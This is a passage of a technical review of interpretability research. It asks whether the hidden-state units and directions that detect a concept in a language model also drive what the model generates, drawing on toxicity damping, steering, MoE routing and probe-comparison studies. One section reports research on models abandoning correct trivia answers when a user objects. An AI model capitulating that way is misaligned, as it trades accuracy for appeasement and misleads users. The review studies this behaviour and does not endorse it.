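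The location of the expert units also fits the keyword explanation. Suau and colleagues found that early layers detected more sense concepts than late ones, especially in GPT-2 Large, but that the first few blocks detected few homographs. They interpret this as a sign that models that generate text accumulate concepts early. A simpler explanation is that early layers still mostly represent the current word, as Hewitt and Liang suspected of ELMo's first layer. Telling two senses of a word apart requires context, which takes more layers to incorporate.

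Homographs are the proper control because their negative sentences also contain the keyword. A pure keyword detector would do no better than chance on them, so the unit that scored 0.9911 for the metal "lead" must respond to something else. That could be the meaning of "lead" in context, or just words that often appear near it, such as "zinc".

This answers the objection for a small minority of concepts. Suau and colleagues set a threshold of 0.985 for homographs, and none of the ten models had a unit that met it for more than 17 of the 297. GPT-2 Medium had such units for 9 homographs and GPT-2 Large for 10. Between the same two models, the number of sense concepts that passed their own threshold rose from 49 to 202. Almost all of the improvement was therefore in concepts that a keyword could explain, although the two thresholds differ.

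The text that GPT-2 writes with these units clamped also doesn't show whether they detect a concept or just a word. Clamping "elevator" units produced scientists who rose into the air and dropped back down. This could happen even if the units only signal that the word "elevator" has appeared, because text containing that word usually goes on to mention things going up and down, and a good language model should make such a continuation more likely. A more direct test would be to score the "bird" units on sentences about sparrows and nests that never use the word "bird", and on sentences that use it only in phrases such as "bird's-eye view".

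### A good ranking is not yet a probability

A unit that passes all these tests would rank texts well by whether they contain the concept, but its values might still not be usable as the probability p(c|x).

The usual test of a probability is calibration, which means that about 70% of the texts to which a classifier assigns a probability of 0.7 should have the concept. Suau and colleagues rank units by average precision and don't convert the units' values into probabilities, so calibration can't be checked yet. An experimenter could fit a curve from unit values to probabilities, but good calibration would then be partly due to the curve.

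The curve would also depend on how common the concept is. At some threshold, a unit might catch 99% of bird sentences and wrongly flag 1% of the others. If half the sentences were about birds, 99% of those it flagged would be correct. If only one sentence in 1,000 were about birds, about 9% would be. A language model deals with the second situation, while the experiments with expert units used something closer to the first. A comparison with the correct probabilities, as in the belief-state experiments, would be more informative, but nobody knows the correct probabilities for "about birds".

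### Answers that a model can rank but doesn't give

The sceptical view gets more support from cases in which a model's hidden states distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones but its text doesn't reflect the difference. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this gap for factual questions. Given a way to score answers, they define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of all pairs of correct and plausible incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher.

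Gekhman and colleagues gave candidate answers three external scores: the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For the internal score, they trained a linear classifier on the model's hidden states for other questions paired with candidate answers. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

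"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the study sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. Measured knowledge was higher with the internal score than with external scores in all three models. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

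For 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model hadn't produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The more distinct wrong answers there were, the more surprising this is. A random score would rank the correct answer first about 5% of the time against 20 wrong answers, but only 0.5% of the time against 200.

However, a model that recognises an answer doesn't necessarily have the information it needs to produce it. The classifier reads hidden states computed from both the question and the candidate answer, whereas the model has only the question when it generates. People often recognise a name they couldn't have recalled, and a transformer may likewise compute the link between a person and their spouse only once both names are in its input. The 9% may therefore reflect a limit on recall rather than a failure to use information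 that was available during generation. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because the "True" score is also computed with the candidate answer in the input and still ranked answers less well.

The classifier might also be detecting something other than truth, such as how strongly the model associates the answer with the question. A widely repeated mistake could then score as high as a fact. On questions about record labels and authors, strongly associated answers are usually correct, so these questions rarely distinguish truth from strength of association.

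The signal, whatever it is, can be used from outside the model. When Gekhman and colleagues sampled many answers and let the classifier choose one, accuracy was 12% higher in relative terms than with the model's default answer. This extends evidence they cite from Orgad and colleagues (2024) that classifiers on hidden states can help select better answers. In practice, the method is also close to the external view, since a trained discriminator chooses the answer even though the language model supplies its input.

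### A correctness signal that steering could not exploit

If a model's hidden states show whether its reasoning is correct, steering them towards "correct" might improve the reasoning. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, using a transformer with only three million parameters that they trained from scratch on an arithmetic puzzle. The puzzle gives six numbers and a target. For example, if the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425, one solution is 10 × 50 − 75. The transformer combines two numbers at a time and can go back to an earlier state when it reaches a dead end.

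The puzzle suits this purpose because a program can check at each step whether the target is still reachable. Nwadike and colleagues generated 115,367 solution attempts and trained linear probes to predict reachability and whether the final answer would be correct. The probes for the final answer did better than chance early in an attempt, and their AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end.

Nwadike and colleagues then steered the transformer using the weights of a probe, the mean difference between correct and incorrect attempts, or a vector optimised directly to make correct final answers more likely. None consistently helped. When they compared steering at different attention heads, testing each setting on 256 new problems, no setting corrected more than five answers. One mean-difference setting corrected five and spoiled four, one optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three, and probe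 directions applied to all 22 available heads corrected three and spoiled seven. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

The experiment could have missed a small benefit. The transformer normally solves about 71% of problems, so only about 74 of the 256 were left to correct, and a margin of five to three could easily be chance. But the experiment rules out a large and reliable improvement from these directions, and it is a clear case in which an AUROC of 0.94 didn't lead to control.

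It is less clear that the transformer doesn't use the signal. Nwadike and colleagues note that their interventions did change how long the attempts were and how often the transformer went back. The transformer may go back when it detects a dead end, in which case steering towards "correct" would suppress a step it needed. Information that a solution is correct also doesn't determine which two numbers to combine next. The optimised vector failed too, although it wasn't built to match any correctness signal, so the difficulty may lie in improving arithmetic with one fixed vector, whatever the transformer reads from its own states.

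### Why a topic may differ from correctness

Defenders of the internal view can reply that correctness is an unusual concept. A topic changes the probabilities of many words, so a model that ignored it would predict text badly throughout training. Tracking whether an answer is true helps prediction less directly, especially since training texts contain mistakes. If a model doesn't use its correctness signal when generating text, that is therefore poor evidence that it also ignores topic or sentiment.

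The probing literature gives this reply some support. BERT predicted words much less accurately without part-of-speech information, which constrains the next word about as directly as a topic does. Belinkov's review describes a 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's hidden states. The adjustment had little effect on ordinary text but improved the model's performance on sentences designed to test agreement. A later study in the review, by Lovering and colleagues, found that the easier a property was to extract, the more a model's predictions tended to agree with it. This conflicts with the lack of correlation that Elazar and colleagues reported, and Belinkov doesn't treat either result as final.

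Still, the reply defends a weaker claim than the one Suau and colleagues make. A model can depend heavily on a text's topic while representing it in a pattern spread over thousands of units. The few units that detect the topic best might be by-products of that pattern, with little influence of their own at normal values. Clamping can't rule this out, because it sets the units far from their normal values. To find out whether the model relies on its "bird" units, an experimenter has to remove the information they carry and test whether the model can still write about birds.

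## Does generation depend on the units that detect a concept?

The self-conditioning hypothesis holds that the same units detect a concept and carry it into the continuation. If so, forcing a model's "bird" units on should add birds to the continuation, and disabling them in a passage about birds should remove them. Supporting the hypothesis requires both results, because the first shows that the units can produce the concept and the second shows that the model relies on them to do so.

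Clamping alone is weak evidence that generation reuses the units that detect a concept. A unit's input weights determine when it is active, and its output weights determine what it then adds to later computations. Clamping overrides the input weights, so its effect depends only on the output weights and the chosen value. For example, if a unit responded to gardening terms but its output weights favoured the names of birds, clamping it would produce bird names even though the unit detects gardening.

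The ranking experiment by Suau and colleagues partly answers this objection, because forcing on the best detectors of "man" and "woman" changed the pronoun more than forcing on random units did. But it doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses these units when they aren't forced on. The same is unknown for the 2017 sentiment unit, since neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest disabled it while the network was generating text.

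### Why setting units to zero may fail

Suau and colleagues report in their 2022 paper that setting expert units to zero was not an effective way to remove a concept. They give no figures, and don't say which concepts they tried or how many units they set to zero. Taken at face value, the result is evidence against reuse, but there are at least three ways a model could rely on its expert units and still generate the concept after those units are set to zero.

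One explanation is redundancy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log odds of a continuation about birds start at −4, and that 200 units each add 0.04 in bird text. The log odds are then +4, a probability of 98%. Setting the best 30 units to zero subtracts 1.2, which lowers the probability only to 94%. Clamping the same 30 units in other text has a much larger effect, because it holds each unit at its average peak. In the earlier example, "I saw a sparrow today", the peak was 3.75 times the average over the sentence. At that ratio, the 30 clamped units add 30 × 0.04 × 3.75 = 4.5, which raises the probability from 2% to 62%. A model could therefore use all 200 units in everything it writes about birds, and an experimenter would still find that clamping 30 of them induces the concept but zeroing them doesn't remove it.

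The experimenters may also have disabled too few units. With enough redundancy, removing a concept takes many more units than inducing it.

Finally, zero may not be a neutral value for a disabled unit. If a unit averages −2 in ordinary text and 1 in bird text, setting it to zero in ordinary text moves it two-thirds of the way towards "bird". This doesn't matter if the next step of the computation cuts off negative values, but that is true of only some of the units that Suau and colleagues surveyed. A better way to disable a unit is to set it to its average value in text without the concept.

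### Turning units down instead of off

All three returned to the problem in *Whispering Experts*, with toxic language as the concept. The paper ranked units by AUROC this time, based on how well each unit's highest value in a comment separated 500 toxic Wikipedia comments from 2,000 others. It then measured how the toxicity of a model's text changed as more units were disabled.

In MPT-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, setting a small number of units to zero reduced toxicity slightly. Beyond about 2,000 units, both toxicity and perplexity rose. Halving the units' values worked better than zeroing them, and could be applied to up to about 4,000 units. The best setting cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92. Halving random sets of units instead raised perplexity but hardly changed toxicity. This control is the paper's most important result on reuse, because it rules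 out the possibility that damaging any units on this scale would make a model less toxic.

The number of units and the amount of damping both have to be tuned for each model. The team's final method, AurA, avoids this by multiplying the value of every unit with an AUROC above 0.5 by

α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

AurA reduces a unit with an AUROC of 0.9 to 20% of its value, and one with 0.6 to 80%. It would reduce a perfect detector to zero, but the best toxicity detectors in these models had an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.90. AurA also reduces roughly half of the units unrelated to toxicity, because their AUROC is above 0.5 by chance. With 2,500 comments, such a unit exceeds 0.5 by about 0.01 on average, so it loses only about 2% of its value. Because each unit's scaling factor is fixed, engineers can build it into the model's weights, and the modified model runs as fast as the original.

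To test AurA, the team had each model continue each of 5,000 prompts 25 times and scored the continuations with a separate toxicity classifier. They computed the modified model's perplexity on a fixed set of Wikipedia text, so perplexity here measures damage to the model rather than the fluency of its continuations.

| Model | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, zeroing | Toxicity, AurA | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, zeroing | Perplexity, AurA |
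|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 29.07 | 28.90 | 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 7.63 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.240 | 5.72 | 5.78 | 5.98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 |

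The zeroing results use whichever number of units reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by 2 or more. Even with this advantage, zeroing did little in the first five models, which agrees with the 2022 paper. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of the models in that paper, it lowered toxicity by only 9%. AurA lowered it by 24% in the same model and by 53% in Falcon-7B. Weakening many units reduced toxicity more than silencing a few, as one would expect if the concept is spread over many units.

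In Llama 2 and Mistral, however, zeroing worked better than AurA, cutting toxicity by 65% and 73% respectively. General damage to the model might explain part of the result in Llama 2, whose average score on five question-answering tests fell from 52.9 to 48.9, but Mistral's average barely changed. These two models use a different kind of feed-forward layer, which multiplies two sets of units together, so a zero in either set makes the product zero. That may be why zeroing works so well in them, but the paper doesn't settle the explanation.

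Disabling the right units does reduce toxicity, at least, by an amount that depends on the model and the method, so the 2022 failure does not hold for expert units in general. AurA doesn't show whether zero is a neutral value, because it also moves units towards zero. Its experiments covered only toxicity, so nobody yet knows whether it would stop a model from writing about birds.

The units AurA weakens may also not be detectors in the sense that reuse requires. A unit that becomes active when the model is about to write a swear word would separate toxic comments from others just as well as a unit that responds to the tone of the preceding text. Weakening it would make the text less toxic, but its role would be to choose words rather than classify the input. Toxic prompts help to distinguish the two. If the weakened units were the main route by which toxicity in the input reaches the output,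 AurA should have made the output's toxicity depend much less on the prompt's. In Falcon-7B, it lowered the toxicity score from 0.737 to 0.522 after toxic prompts and from 0.286 to 0.087 after other prompts. A toxic prompt still made toxic continuations far more likely, so most of that influence must take another route or pass through what remains of these units.

AurA also changed more than toxicity. Falcon-7B's score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 38.2% to 22.7%, partly because the modified model answered in full sentences, which the test counts as wrong. For example, it wrote "The Orioles come from Baltimore" instead of "Baltimore". Accepting longer answers reduced the drop from 15.5 points to about 9. These units therefore also affect how the model phrases ordinary answers.

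### Removing a direction from the hidden states

Other recent experiments disable a hidden-state direction, which can combine information from any number of units. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied how models give up a correct answer for a wrong one when a user objects. They tested eight models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 568 trivia questions. After each answer, the user pushed back, for example by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

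For each model, they computed the mean difference between the hidden states before the model reversed itself and those before it held firm, comparing only replies to the same question. They tested each direction on held-out questions, having set 0.70 in advance as the lowest usable AUROC. No model below seven billion parameters reached this level. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.778, Qwen2.5-14B 0.720 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.710.

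Aamir and Bin Adil then removed the direction from the hidden states at every layer and repeated the conversations, but only in three of the eight models.

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Reversals before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

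Removing the direction prevented about a quarter of the reversals in Qwen2.5-7B. It had no measurable effect in Llama-3.1-8B, and the interval is narrow enough to exclude an improvement as large as Qwen's. The information can be read from Llama, but the model doesn't seem to depend on it, at least along the direction that reads it best. The software used for the removal complicates this result because it made Llama repeat itself in 13% of conversations, whether or not it removed the direction.

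Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether its direction matters, but three models are too few to support this. They say that removing the direction "moves nothing" in Qwen2.5-1.5B, yet the interval includes a fall of 4.8 points, so the effect could be as large as in Qwen2.5-7B. They postponed testing Qwen2.5-14B, the natural fourth case, because of its cost.

The positive result also lacks a control that Elazar and colleagues used with BERT, removing a random direction from the same model. Aamir and Bin Adil instead used the weak direction in the 1.5-billion-parameter model as their control. The direction could also partly encode the wording of the pushback. Each question appeared once with each type of pushback, so when the model reversed its answer to a question in one case and kept it in another, the wording always differed. Removing the direction might therefore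 make the model less sensitive to the objection itself. Directions computed separately for each type of pushback pointed broadly the same way, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Confidence and the choice not to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers and recorded each model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its choice. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, which was not to answer. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, confidence without the fifth option predicted when the model would later use it. Each increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty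 or subject matter did.

To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues steered Google's Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence, and computed the difference between the model's average hidden states for the two groups at the end of the prompt. Adding this vector at a single layer should raise confidence, and subtracting it should lower it. On 500 new questions, the model abstained on 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence, averaged over layers 30 to 40. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

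The direction can clearly control abstention, but it is less clear that it represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, which was the fifth option. The low-confidence questions were therefore also the ones where the model came closest to choosing that option, with an average probability of 0.27 compared with 0.12 for the others. A vector that simply favours or disfavours the fifth option would fit the same data, and adding it would change the abstention rate through its effect on the output, whatever it detects.

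Kumaran and colleagues use a mediation analysis to divide the effect of steering between causal paths. They attribute 67.1% of it to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how the model acts on a given level of confidence. But the model always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option was more probable than any answer. The "shift in confidence" is the change in the gap between those probabilities, so it is bound to account for much of the change in behaviour, even if steering acted only on the fifth option.

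To test whether the model relies on the confidence direction, researchers could remove it and check whether the model still abstains more often when it is less confident. If the model relies on the direction, removing it should make abstention rates similar on easy and hard questions. Kumaran and colleagues pushed the direction up and down, which changes the overall abstention rate but can't show whether the model uses the direction to decide which questions to abstain on.

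### Forcing a route through a mixture-of-experts model

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) ran both tests on mixture-of-experts models in *What MoE Routing Controls*. In each layer of these models, a router sends every token to a few of many small networks, called experts, which are unrelated to expert units. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 of these networks in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per token. The study asked whether sending tokens through the networks that a concept's own words usually activate would make the model write about that concept.

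They ran words such as "prayer" and "scripture" through the model, noted which network the router favoured most often in each layer, and called this sequence the concept's path. During generation, they raised the router's score for the networks on that path in layers 16 to 31. For comparison, they did the same with random paths.

To check that a path didn't just repeat the words used to find it, Athmaram and colleagues built a religion path from Chinese words and measured its effect on English ones. After neutral prompts such as "Let me tell you about", English religion words were 7.1 times as probable as with a random path, and words on a second list they had set aside were 12.4 times as probable. But the generated text hardly changed. When they tested money, the share of money words stayed near 1%, no higher than with a random path.

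A path for punctuation did change the text. When Athmaram and colleagues sent the colon before a Python type along the path for a colon in a clock time, the share of digits in the output rose from 9% to 79%. Steering only the first four tokens raised it to 60%. They suggest that each digit makes another more likely, and suspect that concept words don't have this effect.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that religion words were very unlikely to begin with. Their probability rose about sevenfold, from 0.0012 to 0.0083 per token, but even if the model sampled at the higher rate throughout, only about 15% of 20-token continuations would contain one. At the same steering strength, the probability of a clock-time token reached 0.457.

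The results varied greatly across nine concepts. In this comparison, religion words became about 20 times as likely as with a random path, money words 6.3 times and law words 2.4 times, though the law path had no effect on held-out words. The paths for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time had no reliable effect. The nature path made nature words less likely and religion words more likely. A path that a concept's words share therefore doesn't necessarily produce the concept. The same gap between input and output makes clamping hard to interpret.

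Forcing a route also gives the chosen network unusually large influence. The router's top-ranked network normally contributes about 42% of the layer's combined output, whereas a forced network contributed about 96%. At a setting close to the normal level, the religion networks still made religion words 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model, although the increase was not statistically significant for held-out words. The effect disappeared at an equal share of one-eighth.

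To test reliance, Athmaram and colleagues removed a single network that the router had chosen by itself, and compared the result with removing another network from the same layer. Over 64 prompts about religion, the difference in the probability of religion words between the two removals was −0.26 percentage points (interval −0.62 to 0.04), with the lower probability after removing the target network. The removal had no clear effect, as with zeroing in 2022, and for a similar reason. One network in one layer is a small part of a path, and the other networks may make up for its loss. Athmaram and colleagues haven't yet removed a whole path.

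### Using a concept and being able to name it

The concepts in these experiments may also have more than one representation with different roles. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to find the representations that let a model name a concept. For each word in the vocabulary and each layer, the method calculates the direction in which changing the hidden state would most increase the model's tendency to say that word, immediately or later in the text, on average over 1,000 prompts. Combinations of a few of these directions form what the paper calls the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states.

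In one experiment, researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the direction for "soccer" with the direction for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". To test whether any representation of the concept would have this effect, they took the average hidden state for each concept, relative to other concepts, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside held only 6–7% of the variance. They then swapped each part separately, scaling both changes to the same size. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

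They then combined forcing with disabling. They swapped the larger part while holding the relevant J-space values at their original levels, so that later layers could not copy the new concept into the J-space. The remaining 5% fell to zero. The combined test is stronger than either test alone because it shows that the small effect of the larger part had passed through the J-space.

This matters for the debate over probes because most of the information that could be used to recognise a concept may contribute almost nothing to a given behaviour. A unit or a probe could detect "soccer" perfectly from the other 93% of the variance. However, the comparison favours the J-space, since the method selects directions for their effect on the words a model says, and we should expect those directions to be better at changing those words.

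The study also includes evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on these representations. The experimenters trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing those representations largely undid the improvement.

Ordinary writing seems to depend much less on the J-space. According to Anthropic, Claude could still converse normally without it but lost its higher-order abilities. An experiment with Sonnet 4.5 suggests why. When experimenters asked the model when the events of a passage took place, "past" appeared in its J-space as it read. When they asked it only to predict the next word, "past" didn't appear, but the model still chose a word that fitted the tense, so it must have represented and used the tense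 somewhere else. A concept such as "about birds" might work the same way. If so, disabling the representation that lets a model name the topic would not stop it from writing about birds.

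## Is the best detector of a concept also the best way to produce it?

If a model uses the same classifier to detect a concept and to produce it, the direction in its hidden states that detects the concept should also be good for producing it. Researchers can test this by finding the best direction for each task and comparing the two, or by using one direction for both tasks and measuring how well it works.

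*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) makes the strongest theoretical case that the best detector of a concept is also the best way to produce it. The hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions. Some researchers had taken this to mean that a direction measures a concept, and others that adding a direction changes it. The paper relates the two ideas at the last step of the computation, where the model takes the dot product of the final hidden state f(x) with each output vector g(y).

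For the concept of sex, as in the work of Jiang and colleagues, g(queen) − g(king) and g(woman) − g(man) share roughly one direction, d. The product f(x)·d measures how strongly the context favours female words, so d works as a probe. Steering uses a direction s, the difference between the hidden states of two contexts that differ only in the sex of the person they describe. Adding s to another hidden state should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting any concept that can vary independently of sex, such as whether the text is in French.

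The steering direction s can differ from the probe direction d because s must leave other concepts unchanged. Adding the s for "female" leaves the language unchanged only if s is perpendicular to the probe for "French". If the probes for "female" and "French" overlap, steering along d changes the language as well. Park and colleagues therefore measure angles with a causal inner product, a rule under which independent concepts are perpendicular. If the matrix M defines this rule, s is proportional to Md, and in the new geometry the same direction both detects and produces the concept. They estimate M as the inverse of the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-7B, most of the 27 concepts they tested were nearly perpendicular to each other under this rule, as the theory requires.

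In this theory, unity means that a fixed transformation takes one direction to the other, even if the two differ in the model's own coordinates. The result applies to the final hidden state and to concepts that a pair of words can express. It doesn't establish whether truthfulness, for example, works the same way in a middle layer.

### What noise does to a detector

Random variation between texts gives another reason for the directions to differ. Let Δμ be the mean difference and Σ the within-class covariance, which records how much hidden states vary among texts with the same label. The linear score that best separates the two groups of texts then has the weights

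w = Σ⁻¹ Δμ

This is exact if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance.

In an invented example, a hidden state has only two coordinates, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the mean difference is (1, 1). Dividing each coordinate of the mean difference by its variance gives the detector (0.25, 4), which lies about 41° from the mean difference. The detector reaches an AUROC of 0.93, while scoring texts along the mean difference gives 0.75.

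The detector gives almost no weight to the first coordinate because it is too noisy to provide much evidence, even though the concept shifts both coordinates equally far. Ranking units individually also favors the second coordinate, which has an AUROC of 0.92 by itself, compared with 0.64 for the first. A search for expert units would therefore pick the second and might miss the first.

This angle alone doesn't refute reuse. Suppose later layers use exactly the detector's score to set how much the model writes about the concept. A push of length 1 raises the score by 4.0 along the detector and by 3.0 along the mean difference, but the best push also depends on what else it disturbs. If later layers work poorly on unusual hidden states, moving the second coordinate, which varies little, does more damage than moving the first equally far. Multiplying each of the detector's weights by the variance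 of its coordinate gives the push that raises the score most for a given disturbance, measured in standard deviations. Here that push is (1, 1), the mean difference again. So a model could use the best detector to control its writing and still respond best to a push along the mean difference. Testing this requires measuring how a push affects both the concept and everything else.

### Equal detection, unequal steering

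*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on both detecting and producing concepts. It used two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 responses that contained it, and Gemma's ordinary responses served as negatives. The detection test also included harder negatives, which use a related word in a sense that doesn't match the concept.

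To test steering, Wu and colleagues added each method's direction to Gemma's hidden states while the model followed everyday instructions. A language model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

| Source of the direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
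|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Main direction of differences between random pairs of states | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Main direction of variation among positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

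The linear probe and the mean difference were statistically indistinguishable at detection, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high at steering. Choosing a sparse autoencoder's feature by its AUROC instead of its label greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The rank correlation between detection and steering scores is only about 0.29, though eight methods are too few to estimate it reliably.

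ReFT-r1 shows that one direction can both detect a concept and produce it well. Wu and colleagues train a single vector so that adding it makes responses with the concept more likely, and during training they use the vector's own detection scores to set how strongly it is added. The trained vector detected concepts about as well as any other method and steered far better than the mean difference. Training a direction only to detect doesn't usually find one that does both, because many different directions separate the examples almost perfectly and most of them steer badly.

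The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to probes. Wu and colleagues set the size of each push by multiplying the largest detection score along that direction by one of 14 factors. In the two-coordinate example, scores vary only about a third as much along the detector as along the mean difference, so the same factor would tend to produce a smaller push along the detector. Choosing the best factor for each concept may have made up for this, but the comparison did not hold side effects equal.

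In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply that *AxBench* underestimated sparse autoencoders. They looked for features that were active on Stack Exchange posts with a given user-assigned tag, such as "baseball", and inactive on other posts. After filtering out features that seemed to have little influence on the output, they kept the 50 best matches. When they clamped these features in Gemma 2 9B, the scores for several forums came close to the scores Wu and colleagues report for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but remained below those for prompting.

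Removing the filter for influence on the output lowered the scores only modestly, so features chosen purely as detectors steered fairly well, as reuse predicts. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the tags that some feature matched well, whereas Wu and colleagues started from a fixed list of concepts. The tags were also simpler than the labels in *AxBench*, and prompting improved with them too. The choice of steering strength is unlikely to explain the gap, because Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe *AxBench* as using one strength for all features.

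A sparse autoencoder's feature uses one vector, from the encoder, to detect a concept and another, from the decoder, to steer. Jørgensen and Hansen expect the two to differ for much the same reason as in the two-coordinate example. The encoder's vector has to allow for irrelevant variation, whereas the decoder's vector describes what the feature adds to the hidden state. Their result supports the idea that one feature can both detect and steer, but not that the detecting direction does the steering.

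### Comparing directions at equal side effects

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, controlled for side effects and tested a whole range of directions between the detector and the mean difference:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, differences in variance matter less and the direction approaches the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, λ = 10 gives a direction proportional to (0.73, 1), only about 9° from the mean difference. A real hidden state has more coordinates than there are example texts, so Σ has no inverse and λ must be positive. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate.

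They tested truthfulness, using true and false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, and sentiment, using Yelp reviews. They measured the steering effect for truthfulness as the change in the probability of a true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they measured the change in the log odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones after "Overall, the experience was". They measured side effects by how much steering along each direction changed the next-token probabilities on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, and compared all directions at the same small level of side effects.

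The table shows where detection and steering worked best, and how strongly the direction at λ = τ, which is at or near the best detector, steered compared with the mean difference. The last column comes from a control in which Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for detection and steering.

| Concept | Model | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at λ = τ, matched texts |
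|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | 1–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5 9B | τ | 100–316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 3 12B | 0.3–1τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5 9B | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 3 12B | τ | 10–32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The best direction for steering was always closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. The best detectors reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment at ten depths in each model, the same order held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the best ranges for detection and steering overlapped in four of those 59. The exception was in an early layer of Llama, where steering for truthfulness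 hardly worked.

Sentiment looked like a partial exception when the detector read more of each review than steering acted on. The detector read up to 120 words, while steering acted on the first 24 words followed by the start of a new sentence. In this setup, the best detectors steered about as well as the mean difference, and intermediate directions did 27% to 56% better. When both used the shorter text, the direction at λ = τ lost much of its effect, and intermediate directions kept their advantage only in Qwen. Sadeghi and Becker attribute most of the difference between sentiment and truthfulness to the texts, but the control also shortened the texts from which they estimated the directions, so it doesn't fully isolate the cause.

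Gemma's result of 1.30 for truthfulness overstates how strong the other directions are, because removing an instruction from the prompt weakened the mean difference they are compared with, cutting its effect from 0.56 to 0.19.

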